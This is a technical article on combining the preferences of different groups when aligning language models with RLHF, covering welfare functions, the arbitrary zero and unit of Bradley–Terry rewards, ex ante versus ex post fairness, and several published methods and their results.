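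The axiom that matches the free constants of the Bradley–Terry model lets each person's utilities shift by a different amount. If the rule must also be continuous and count any change that benefits everyone as an improvement, it must be a weighted sum with non-negative weights. If it must also treat everyone alike, it must be the plain sum, even without continuity. D'Aspremont and Gevers use an argument by the mathematician John Milnor for this last result. For example, the group values (3, 0) and (1, 2) have the same sum, so the rule must rank them equally.

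1. Names do not matter, so sort each list from low to high. This gives (0, 3) and (1, 2).
2. Constants do not matter, so subtract the smaller of the two entries in each position from both lists. Taking away 0 in the first position and 2 in the second leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0).
3. Sort again. Both lists are now (0, 1), so the rule must be indifferent between them, and therefore between (3, 0) and (1, 2).

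The same steps, repeated as often as necessary, work for any two lists with equal sums. The list (1, 2) scores higher under both the minimum (1 to 0) and the product (2 to 0). Both rules treat the groups alike, so the step they violate is step 2.

A developer can still pursue Nash or egalitarian welfare, but needs information that comparisons within each group do not contain. The result is not a moral argument against either, and it does not determine the weights in a weighted sum. Shirali and colleagues regard the equally weighted average as the natural choice because weighting people unequally needs a strong justification, though they add that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

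The proposition applies only when f scores a response using that response's rewards alone. The Borda count falls outside it because it scores each response against the others. This lets it give the same ranking whatever the constants are, even though it is not affine. According to Shirali and colleagues, scoring responses against each other also makes the Borda count sensitive to sampling.

### The unit depends on how noisily people answer

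So far we have treated a reward gap of 1 as meaning the same thing in every group. This is a separate assumption, and even averaging the groups' rewards relies on it.

Suppose u_g is how strongly group g really feels about each response, and s_g is how noisily its members answer. They then choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

σ((u_g(y₁) − u_g(y₂))/s_g).

A standard Bradley–Terry fit sets the noise scale to 1 for every group, so it recovers u_g/s_g, the group's utility divided by its noise scale, up to an additive constant. A group may have a large learned reward gap because its members care a great deal or because they answer consistently.

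Suppose the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0 in group 1, and 0, 0.5 and 1 in group 2, so that all three have the same average. Group 2's members may answer as carefully as group 1's, in which case these are their true rewards. But they could also care twice as much, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and answer twice as noisily. The comparisons would look the same in both cases. In the noisy case, the true rewards of the two groups sum to 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C, so C has the highest average.

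Adding any constant to a group's reward leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit, however, is determined once the analyst assumes how noisy each group's choices are. Equal noise may not be a fair assumption, because groups can differ in how well they know the language or the subject, how much time they take and how clearly they understand the instructions.

Disagreement within a group also distorts the scale, because it shrinks the learned gap just as pooling does across groups. If three quarters of a group's members rate y₁ four points above y₂ and the rest rate it four points below, the group produces the same data as one whose members all rate y₁ 1.05 points above y₂.

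Methods for learning the average usually assume a common zero point and unit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) sets the unit by assuming that every user's random errors are the same size, and the zero point by assuming that one reference option is worth zero to everyone. In a simplified setting where the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the paper shows that ordinary pooled RLHF recovers a weighted average of the users' utilities. Each user's weight is the variance of that user's choices, so people who are nearly certain what they prefer get less weight than people who waver.

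Fitting each group separately removes this discount, which a developer who wants the average should want. But each group's whole learned reward then enters the sum, so a group that answers more consistently than another gains proportionally more influence, whether or not its members care more.

The standard argument for adding utilities does not provide a unit either. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both choose between lotteries according to the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Aouad and colleagues cite the theorem to defend the average, though they note that their own utilities concern definite outcomes rather than lotteries. The axioms do not fix the zero or the unit of each person's utility, so an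 analyst still has to decide how to align the units before adding the utilities.

D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if every group's zero and unit can be changed independently without affecting the ranking, the only possible rules are dictatorships, in which one group's strict preference always prevails. The theorem assumes that the ranking of two options depends only on the groups' utilities for those two, and that a change benefiting everyone counts as an improvement. The free zeros already restrict the rule to a weighted sum, apart from how it breaks ties. Suppose a change helps group 1, hurts group 2 and raises the sum. If group 2 has any weight, multiplying its utilities by a large enough number makes the sum fall, which reverses the ranking. Since changing a group's unit must not affect the ranking, group 2 must have zero weight, and the same argument applies to every group but one.

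### What each rule needs

The two changes above, adding 1 to group 1's rewards and doubling both group 2's rewards and its noise, leave every comparison probability unchanged. A rule that depends on information the comparisons lack will give a different result after at least one of these changes. The table gives the share of A in the best mixture of A and C.

| Rule | Original rewards | Group 1 plus 1 | Group 2 doubled | What the rule needs |
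|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Any | Any | 0% | A common unit |
| Minimum | 50% | 0% | 67% | A common unit and a common zero |
| Nash product | 50% | 0% | 50% | A zero for each group, no common unit |
| Largest regret | 50% | 50% | 33% | A common unit, no zero |
| Votes | Any | Any | Any | Neither |

A group's regret is how much value it loses under the shared policy compared with the policy that is best for it. The rule in the table minimizes the largest regret. Adding a constant to a group's reward leaves its regret unchanged, because both policies' values shift equally, but changing the unit rescales that group's regret relative to the others'.

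Doubling group 2's rewards pushes the average and the minimum in opposite directions. The average now gives only C, group 2's favourite, whereas the minimum gives A two thirds of the time. This happens because multiplying a group's values by k in a power mean has the same effect as multiplying its weight by k^p. Doubling a group's rewards therefore doubles its weight when p = 1, but reduces its weight when p is negative, because the group looks better off. At p = 0 the factor is 1 for any k, so the Nash product needs no common unit. All other power means with p below 1 need both a common unit and a common zero.

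The Nash product still needs a zero point, which is a substantial requirement. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, the zero is the status quo, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and the product multiplies their gains over it. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this definition does not rank options that leave anyone at or below the status quo. In their 1979 axioms for the Nash social welfare function, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura instead set the zero at a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone. Every realistic option then counts as a gain, but someone has to specify that state.

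Using the minimum to combine rewards requires comparing levels between people. As d'Aspremont and Gevers state, it must make sense to say that one person is worse off with A than another is with C. If the options are fixed and the policy never randomises, that is enough, and the same increasing transformation can be applied to everyone's numbers without changing the choice. Expected values also require the sizes of gaps within each group to be meaningful.

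None of these demands apply to voting, because votes don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from d'Aspremont and Gevers, three selfish people divide a cake. Every available division gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest equally between the other two. Majority voting and the Borda count both rank a division higher the less the first person gets. A rule that used comparable utilities could take into account that the first person is already the worst off.

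### Supplying the missing zero and unit

A non-linear rule therefore requires a zero, and usually a unit, from outside the comparisons. Zhong and colleagues set the zero by convention. In their model, a group's reward is a group-specific weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, plus a constant C₀ that is the same for every group. They make C₀ large enough to outweigh the most negative possible weighted sum, so that all group rewards are positive and the Nash product is well defined. They say that a different C₀ may lead to a different optimal policy, and that their guarantees hold only for the constant they fixed.

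Nash welfare penalizes inequality less as C₀, the constant added to every group's value, gets larger. Suppose two policies give the groups values of (3, 0) and (1, 1) before C₀ is added. With C₀ = 0 the products are 0 and 1, so the equal pair wins. With C₀ = 1 both products are 4. With C₀ = 2 they are 10 and 9, so the unequal pair wins. If the weighted sums can range from −3 to 3, C₀ must exceed 3 to keep every value positive, and the unequal pair wins for any such C₀. As C₀ grows, Nash welfare ranks policies more like the average does. Ranking by the minimum avoids this problem because adding the same constant to every group cannot change which policy has the highest minimum.

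Sharing one constant across groups also does not make their zeros comparable. The features typically come from the inner layers of a language model, where the origin is arbitrary. Shifting all features by a fixed vector does not change how any group compares responses, but it generally adds a different constant to each group's reward. Sharing one constant therefore assumes that a response whose features are all zero is equally good for every group, and there may be no response with those features.

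An anchor that people can inspect is better in this respect. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) assumes a known baseline policy whose expected reward is the same number C on every objective. Its objectives are mostly qualities such as safety and helpfulness, but it treats the groups of Zhong and colleagues as a special case. For groups, this means assuming that the baseline serves every group equally well.

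In the A/B/C example, this removes the stray constant. If the baseline gives the three responses equally often, adding 1 to group 1's rewards also adds 1 to its baseline value, and resetting that value to the constant C removes the 1. Nash and egalitarian welfare then both choose B. But suppose the baseline always answers A. Resetting both groups' baseline values to the constant C treats them as equally well off under A, although A is group 1's favourite and group 2's least favourite. Any move towards response C then appears to benefit group 2 at group 1's expense, from an equal start. Nash and egalitarian welfare both choose A, for every constant C large enough to keep the values non-negative. A reference model that already favours one group would be an unfair baseline in the same way, and the other group could reasonably object to it.

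Regret, which some training methods use to protect the worst-off group, measures how far each group falls short of its best policy. This avoids any judgment about the baseline, but it assumes that all groups are equally satisfied when they get exactly what they want, and it still relies on a common unit. It also makes the ranking of two responses depend again on which others are available. Suppose a new response D becomes available, worth 2 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. Without D, the largest regret was 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B was better. D raises group 1's best value from 1 to 2, and the largest regrets become 1 for A and 1.5 for B. A is now better than B, although neither group values A or B any differently.

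Another approach is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then add them. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. It needs neither a common zero nor a common unit, but Arrow objected that adding an option everyone considers worst can change the top of the ranking. Suppose we add to the original A/B/C example an awful response that group 1 rates at −1 and group 2 at −9. After rescaling, the sums for A, B and C, which were tied before, are 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5. A wins because group 2's preferences among the original three responses now span only a tenth of its scale. D'Aspremont and Gevers think the objection is no longer compelling if everyone's worst imaginable outcome is already among the options. But a language model can produce almost any text, so the worst option would be some extreme string that annotators have probably never rated.

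Scaling by typical rewards instead of extreme ones is more practical. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, do this inside the training algorithm. Ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each response with others to the same prompt, subtracting their mean reward and dividing by their standard deviation. The personalised version sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean μ_g and standard deviation σ_g of all the rewards seen so far for each cluster. A response with reward R then counts as

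(R − μ_g)/σ_g.

If responses typically score 0.3 with one cluster and 0.8 with another, a response that scores 0.3 with the first is average for that cluster, so its normalized reward is about zero. Adding a constant to a cluster's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the normalized rewards once the running statistics reflect the change.

Wang and colleagues assume that the clusters have distinct preferences, that their rewards follow separable distributions and that cluster labels are available during training. Comparing the results across groups also requires assuming that a typical response is equally good for everyone and that an equal spread of rewards means equally strong feelings. A nearly indifferent group with rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 would have the same standardised rewards as a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

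The personalised method correctly predicted which film a user would watch next 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for the ordinary method. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters was 11.3 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the ordinary method. Variational preference learning, a rival method, reached 75.3 percent accuracy but had a gap of 23.2 points. The personalised method's advantage disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so the gain depended on meaningful clusters.

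These results provide little evidence about whether the standardised rewards are comparable between groups. The rewards already had a common zero and unit, because a film prediction is right or wrong by the same standard for every user. The model also receives information about the user's preferences and can answer each cluster differently, whereas in the problem considered here all groups must share one policy.

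Wang and colleagues also illustrate their method with three clusters whose responses pass a test 90, 10 and 50 percent of the time. They calculate that ordinary training gives these clusters learning signals of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, and say that the personalised version corrects the imbalance. But their calculation already uses each cluster's own mean and standard deviation, so the personalised formula gives the same three numbers and the example does not show a correction.

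With one shared policy and fixed μ_g and σ_g, averaging the standardised rewards would give a weighted sum of the original ones, with each group's weight divided by σ_g. Subtracting the mean cannot change which policy maximises that sum, but it centres each group's rewards on zero, so some are negative and the Nash product needs another constant to make them positive. The running mean also depends on the model's past outputs, so a group that the model has served badly gets a low zero point, and even a poor answer can then count as a gain.

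## Applying the welfare function to each response or to expected values

Suppose the developer has found a common zero and unit, so that a reward of 0.4 means the same for every group. A non-linear welfare function can still select the wrong policy if the developer applies it at the wrong moment. The natural recipe is to score each response with every group's reward model, merge the scores into one number,

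r_W(x,y) = W(r₁(x,y), …, r_G(x,y)),

and run ordinary RLHF on r_W. Leaving the KL penalty aside, training then maximises the average of this number over prompts and responses, E[W(r₁, …, r_G)]. But egalitarian and Nash welfare, as defined earlier, take group values as their input, and group values are already averages. They call for the policy with the highest W(E[r₁], …, E[r_G]).

A weighted average gives the same result whether it is applied to each response or to expected values, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Under every other rule in the power-mean family, the two approaches can give different results.

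### A compromise or a coin flip

In the A/B/C example, lower the value of B from 0.5 to 0.4 for both groups, so that the compromise costs something.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A developer who trains on the minimum of the two rewards gives B a score of 0.4 and the other responses 0, so the best policy always answers B. Training on the product has the same result. The coin flip scores 0 under either rule because each response it produces gives one group a reward of 0. But each group gets 0.5 from the coin flip on average, compared with 0.4 from B, so the coin flip scores higher than B when either rule is applied to the group values in the last row.

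A KL penalty softens the disagreement without removing it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, training on the minimum of the rewards produces B 96 percent of the time. Maximising the minimum of the group values, less the same penalty, produces B only 16 percent of the time, and A and C 42 percent each. (That second policy is the one that maximises the groups' average reward less the penalty. It happens to serve both groups equally, and since a minimum never exceeds an average, no other policy can beat it.)

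The error is always an underestimate, because power means with p of at most 1 are concave, so the average of W over many responses never exceeds W of the average rewards. Training on merged rewards therefore tends to undervalue policies that serve different groups at different times. The undervaluation can be extreme. If W is the minimum, B would still score higher even if it were worth only 0.01 to each group.

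The example also works without randomness, using two equally common prompts. On the first, the model can give a response worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2. On the second, it can give one with those values reversed. On either prompt, it can instead give a compromise worth 0.4 to each group. The merged reward selects the compromise both times. If the model favored group 1 on the first prompt and group 2 on the second, both groups would average 0.5 rather than 0.4.

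There is also a halfway option, which averages each group's reward over the responses to one prompt, applies the welfare function, and only then averages over prompts. It allows coin flips on a single prompt but no trades between prompts. For the minimum, the three options lead to these policies:

| Where the minimum applies | One prompt | Two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| To each response | B, 0.4 per group | Compromise on both, 0.4 per group |
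| To each prompt's average | Coin flip, 0.5 per group | Compromise on both, 0.4 per group |
| To the average over all prompts | Coin flip, 0.5 per group | One prompt each, 0.5 per group |

Opportunities for such trades are probably common, since few prompts matter equally to everyone.

### Fair outcomes or fair chances

Whether the merged reward is a mistake depends on which kind of equality the welfare function is meant to protect. Economists distinguish *ex ante* equality, which concerns people's expected utilities, from *ex post* equality, which concerns what they end up with. Applying W to each group's expected value is ex ante, and applying it to single responses is ex post.

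The best-known example comes from Diamond's (1967) comment on Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which made the argument for adding utilities described earlier. In the terms used here, Diamond compared always giving A with flipping a coin between A and C. The utilities sum to 1 either way, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought society should prefer the coin flip because it gives the second person a fair chance.

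His example is usually an objection to the sum, but it applies equally to the minimum of the rewards, which is 0 for both policies. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain why in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. A rule that judges each outcome separately and treats people alike must rank (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good, so its ranking of policies can't depend on whether the same person wins every time.

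Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a society should meet the ordinary standards of rational choice, which include expected utility theory. Amartya Sen objected that this begs the question, since the example tests whether those standards suit a society. Harsanyi also replied that people's identities result from a "great lottery of life". Before that lottery, everyone had the same chance of being the person whom policy A favours, so the coin flip adds no fairness. Mongin and Pivato call this a sophisticated dismissal, but note a later counterargument that lotteries over who one is need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over what one gets.

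Other economists defend ex post equality on its own merits. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico compare a policy that always gives two people utilities of 3 and 1 with a coin flip between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The coin flip gives each person an expected utility of 2, but always leaves one of them at zero. They prefer the first policy, and say that policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Their view favours spending more to prevent disasters that pose a small risk to everyone but would harm a few people severely.

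The ex post approach can favor an option that everyone likes less. Both groups expect 0.5 from the coin flip and 0.4 from B, so each would choose the coin flip, yet B gets the higher merged reward. Mongin and Pivato point out that ex post equality can conflict with the ex ante Pareto principle, under which society should follow preferences that everyone shares. Ex ante equality avoids this conflict as long as welfare rises with each person's expected utility.

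Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, who train agents on several rewards at once, face the same choice but treat it mainly as a question of how the policy will be used. They call the ex ante criterion *scalarised expected returns* and the ex post criterion *expected scalarised returns*. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), the ex ante criterion suits a user who benefits from running a policy many times, and the ex post criterion suits a user who runs it once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first case with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average speed and power use, and the second with a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cannot rely on the average outcome.

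A language model answers so many prompts that a group's average is meaningful, which favours applying W to expected values. But one member of the group may ask a single important question, and good answers to other members do not make up for a harmful answer to that person, which favours applying W to each response.

Mertens and colleagues argue that several timescales can matter in one decision. In their example, a company assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day, a moderate total over a month and a small average over years are each dangerous, so a responsible employer has to limit all three. Mertens and colleagues know of no method that optimises for several timescales at once. Economists have proposed compromise rules, including one by Ralph Keeney and Robert Winkler in 1985 that adds separate terms for ex ante equality, ex post equality and the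 avoidance of catastrophes. In the A/B/C example, if a developer maximises a weighted sum of the minimum group value and the average minimum reward, the coin flip beats B only when the minimum group value has more than 80 percent of the weight.

For language models, expected welfare, which applies W to each response, is easier to optimise than the welfare of expected values. This reverses the usual order. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) optimises expected welfare and calls it the more computationally challenging goal. When an agent acts over many steps, a non-linear function of its total reward does not split into separate contributions from each step, so the agent has to keep track of what each objective has received so far. A model that gives a single response to a prompt takes only one step, so the merged reward r_W is an ordinary reward that any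 RLHF program can maximise. Applying W to expected values is harder because a response's score depends on what else the policy tends to give. Response A adds more welfare if the policy often gives C than if it already gives A most of the time.

### Constants that average out

Applying the welfare function to expected values has another advantage when the rewards come from comparisons. As noted earlier, each group's unknown constants at the different prompts average out to a single shift, whereas a reward merged response by response depends on each constant.

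In the two-prompt example, subtracting 1 from all of group 1's rewards on the first prompt and adding 1 to all of them on the second doesn't change the comparisons. It doesn't change any group value either, because the two shifts cancel. But on the first prompt, the response that favours group 1 is now worth 0 to both groups, while the compromise is worth −0.6 to group 1 and 0.4 to group 2. On the second prompt, the response that favours group 2 is now worth 1 to both groups, while the compromise is worth 1.4 to group 1 and 0.4 to group 2. The compromise used to have the higher minimum reward on both prompts, and now it has the lower one on both.

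Xiong and Singh assume a baseline policy whose average reward is known, which gives one constant per group. In general, these constants are enough to apply a welfare function to expected values, but not to each response.

### One statement for a group to agree on

Some tasks really do call for a single response. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a system that drafts a statement which a small group of people with different political opinions might all accept. A coin flip between two partisan statements would defeat the purpose, so it makes sense to apply the welfare function to each candidate. The rewards here belong to individuals instead of groups, but the method works in the same way:

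1. The participants each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
2. A version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads the question and all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it.
4. A welfare function combines the predictions for each candidate, and the participants see the candidate with the highest welfare.

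The combined reward only ranks finished candidates, and the language model never trains on it directly, so developers can change the welfare function without retraining anything. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups, and had them rate the statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

With the average as the welfare function, the system found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8 percent of rounds on questions that had divided the group. The same language model without the ranking step did so in 31.9 percent. Participants preferred their favourite generated statement to their favourite among the other participants' opinions 65 percent of the time. The statements also depended on whose opinions went in, as people whose opinions the system had secretly left out agreed with the result 0.47 points less on the seven-point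 scale, although they rated its quality about the same.

Changing the welfare function, however, made no reliable difference. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked candidates by the average, the product and the minimum of the predicted scores. If the choice of rule mattered, the statements chosen by each rule should have had the highest agreement as measured by that rule, but no rule showed this advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the statements chosen by the average had higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum, the opposite of what was expected.

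Bakker and colleagues suggest that the average already raised the agreement of the strongest dissenters, so the rules tended to select similar statements. This is plausible because all 16 candidates came from a model that was generating consensus statements. Prediction errors may also have contributed. The minimum depends on one person's predicted score, so a single bad prediction can decide the ranking, whereas errors partly cancel in an average.

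The training data may also explain the null result. Participants had rated statements on an absolute scale, but the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained the reward model to predict which statement each person preferred. These pairs don't show whether one person's scores are generally higher than another's. The researchers assumed for simplicity that scores were comparable between people. If they were not, the lowest predicted score may often have belonged to someone other than the strongest dissenter. Uniformly raising or lowering one person's scores would not change how the average ranks statements. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of welfare function is unimportant in general.

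### Combined rewards in federated training

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained the policy itself on combined rewards. They used a federated setting, where each group keeps its preference data on its own computers and sends the central server only rewards. Their groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions.

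The language model, Gemma-2B-it, had either to predict how likely a typical group was to choose each answer or to rank the answers. In each round of PPO, every group compared the model's output with the group's own predicted distribution of answers and returned a reward for how well they matched. The server then combined the rewards for each question by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule. Every group's reward used the same formula, so there were no unknown constants, and the experiment is a fairly clean test of the combining rules.

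The adaptive rule keeps a record h_g of how well the model has served each group in the past. It gives group g the weight

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/0.1) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/0.1),

so a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. The combined reward is log((1/G) Σ_g exp(α_g r_g)). But if the groups' rewards on the current questions are already similar, the server uses the plain average instead. It measures similarity with a fairness index that equals 1 when all groups receive the same reward, and switches to the average once the index reaches 0.9.

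The table shows results for the ranking task when the groups used a Borda-style reward, which gives more credit for placing the top answers correctly. The average and worst-group scores both use this measure, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Combining rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
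| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average score and the most similar rewards. But the worst-off group did slightly better under training on the plain average than under training on the minimum. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule had the highest worst-group score here, about 0.61, but in their table that number is the average score.

The experiment barely tested the adaptive rule on the prediction task. Before PPO, the fairness index was already 0.98 and 0.97 for two of the three distance-based rewards, well above the threshold at which the rule switches to the average. With those two rewards, the adaptive and average runs have the same published scores on nearly every measure, as expected if the adaptive rule used the average most of the time.

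Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99 and repeated the comparison with three models and a second survey, of groups within the United States. They also specified that they measure the worst-off group by averaging each group's reward over all test questions and taking the lowest average. This is an ex ante standard, but they use it to judge a minimum rule that is ex post, since during training it takes the lowest reward on each question separately.

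The worst group's scores on the international survey were:

| Task and model | Minimum | Average | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, Gemma-2-2B | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Prediction, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.834 |
| Prediction, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.786 | 0.706 | 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.487 |
| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.409 | 0.353 | 0.429 |

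The minimum rule did better than the average rule on the ranking task and with the smallest model, but not on the prediction task with the two larger models. The adaptive rule had the highest worst-group score in all six cases, up to 28 percent above the average rule. On the American survey's ranking task, however, the minimum rule slightly beat the adaptive rule for Llama and Qwen.

The adaptive rule may succeed because it is closer to a welfare function of expected values. Its weights add up to 1, so with many groups each α_g r_g is small, and the logarithm of the average exponential is nearly the average of α_g r_g. The rule therefore behaves much like a weighted sum whose weights shift towards groups with low average rewards in the past. A group can lose on one question and make up for it on others, which is not possible when the rule takes the minimum of each question's rewards. The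 results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The adaptive rule also uses every group's reward at each step, and it may succeed just because this makes training steadier.

### The multi-party method of Zhong and colleagues

Zhong and colleagues apply the welfare function to expected values and also account for errors in the learned rewards. Xiong and Singh describe their method differently, as combining the learned rewards into a new reward and then optimising that. The current text of the paper does not support this description: it first computes each group's expected reward under a policy and then takes the product. (Xiong and Singh's own introduction also writes the power mean for single responses, although the target they go on to optimise uses expected rewards.)

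The method takes comparisons with known group labels and proceeds as follows.

1. Start from the reward model described earlier, a weighted sum of features plus the fixed constant C₀. With d features, each group has a list of d coefficients, θ_g. Assume that these lists are all mixtures of the same k basic lists, with k much smaller than d.
2. Estimate the shared lists and each group's mixture together, by making all the recorded choices as probable as possible. Data from one group thus help to estimate the rewards of the others, although each group keeps its own reward.
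3. Around each estimate of θ_g, draw a confidence set that contains the true coefficients with high probability. The set is wide in directions that the group's comparisons say little about.
4. Score every policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any coefficients in the confidence sets would give it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step makes the method pessimistic. Welfare rises with each group's value, and each group has its own confidence set, so in the worst case every group has its lowest plausible value. A policy that looks good only because of a poorly supported estimate therefore scores much lower. This pessimism matters because the method works offline from a fixed dataset and cannot collect new annotations for the responses it evaluates.

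Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best achievable by no more than a constant times

C* √[(k² + (d k² log d)/G + log(G/δ))/n],

where n is the number of comparisons per group. Halving this bound takes about four times as many comparisons. The middle term is the cost of learning the shared lists, which the groups split between them. C* measures how well the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. If annotators never compared anything similar to those responses, C* is large and the guarantee is of little use.

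Sharing the lists improves on the usual guarantee for separate fits only if k² is much smaller than both d and G. With k = 3, that requires many more than nine groups, so a developer with two or three gets no guaranteed benefit. The researchers also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than C* √(k/n) across all problems of this type.

The same bound holds for utilitarian and egalitarian welfare, so in this analysis protecting the worst-off group requires a similar scale of data to maximising the average. The policy is also approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative would raise one group's value by a substantial proportion without lowering another's. These guarantees assume a correct C₀, known group labels and honest annotators. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that methods of this kind, including their own, can reward people for misreporting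 their preferences.

"Best achievable" has a restricted meaning here, because the whole analysis covers only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. A coin flip is not among them. In the one-prompt example, the egalitarian version of the method would choose B and give each group 0.4, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. In the two-prompt example it would give each group its way once, for a value of 0.5, since that policy involves no randomness. The method can thus trade off gains between prompts but not between repeated answers to one prompt. With many varied prompts, the first kind of trade may achieve most of what randomising would. (The paper does allow randomised policies in its separate treatment of preferences without rewards, which relies on a voting rule.)

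Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation with 24 groups, 3 prompts and 9 possible responses per prompt, so they could check all 729 deterministic policies. The groups fell into three clusters with different preferences, and half of them supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. The method came closer to the best Nash welfare than fitting each group separately did at every sample size, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons for the groups with the least data. Two pooled reward models, one of which gave every group equal weight, stayed well short of the optimum no matter how much data they had. The policies chosen for Nash welfare also beat the pooled model on utilitarian and egalitarian welfare.

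The simulation contains no language model, and a developer could not enumerate policies for a real one. The researchers suggest solving steps 4 and 5 approximately, by alternating between adjusting the policy to raise welfare and adjusting the reward coefficients to lower it. They say such algorithms are computationally heavy, and list scaling the approach to language models as future work.

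## Solving a non-linear welfare problem as a series of weighted sums

Zhong and colleagues could find the best policy in their simulation by checking all 729, but a language model has far too many policies for that. A weighted sum of the groups' rewards is much easier to optimise because it is itself an ordinary reward, and if each group already has its own trained model, the developer doesn't need to do any more training. A policy that maximises a Nash, egalitarian or other concave welfare function also maximises some weighted sum, but the weights depend on the solution, so a method has to search for them.

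### Mixing the groups' own policies

Suppose each group has its own optimal policy π_g, trained from the same reference policy with the same β:

π_g(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r_g(x,y)/β) / Z_g(x).

Take weights w_g that add up to one, raise each policy to the power of its weight, and multiply the results:

Π_g π_g(y|x)^(w_g) = π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_g w_g r_g(x,y)/β) / Π_g Z_g(x)^(w_g).

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so rescaling the probabilities on the right-hand side to add up to one gives the optimal policy for the weighted sum of the groups' rewards, Σ_g w_g r_g. This policy is the weighted geometric mixture of the groups' policies. Each group's arbitrary constant drops out in the rescaling, and policies trained with DPO work as well as policies trained on a reward model.

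In the original A/B/C example with β = 1, group 1's own policy gives A, B and C 51, 31 and 19 percent of the time, and group 2's gives them 19, 31 and 51 percent of the time. An equal mixture gives each response a third of the time, which is right because the three tie on average. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture gives A 42 percent of the time, B 33 percent and C 25 percent.

The product of policies is the utilitarian optimum, even though it looks like the Nash product. Nash welfare multiplies the groups' values, which are averages over many responses, whereas the product of policies multiplies probabilities separately for each response.

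*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen et al., 2024) turns the formula into a way of generating text called multi-objective decoding. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For each token, the program raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product. Changing the weights requires no retraining, but all the models have to share a tokenizer and run at once.

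Picking tokens one by one only approximates the mixture over whole responses. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in a toy experiment with GPT-2. They multiplied the model's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for physicists who also write. Multiplying token by token favoured openings that suit both prompts, such as "a", and so led to "a great guy". Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favoured "Carl Sagan". As a check, they had GPT-2 score the same 200 answers after "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-answer product and only 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

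The proposed remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial texts in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the intended mixture, and replaces poor ones with copies of better ones. It converges to the true mixture as the number of texts grows, but more texts require more computation.

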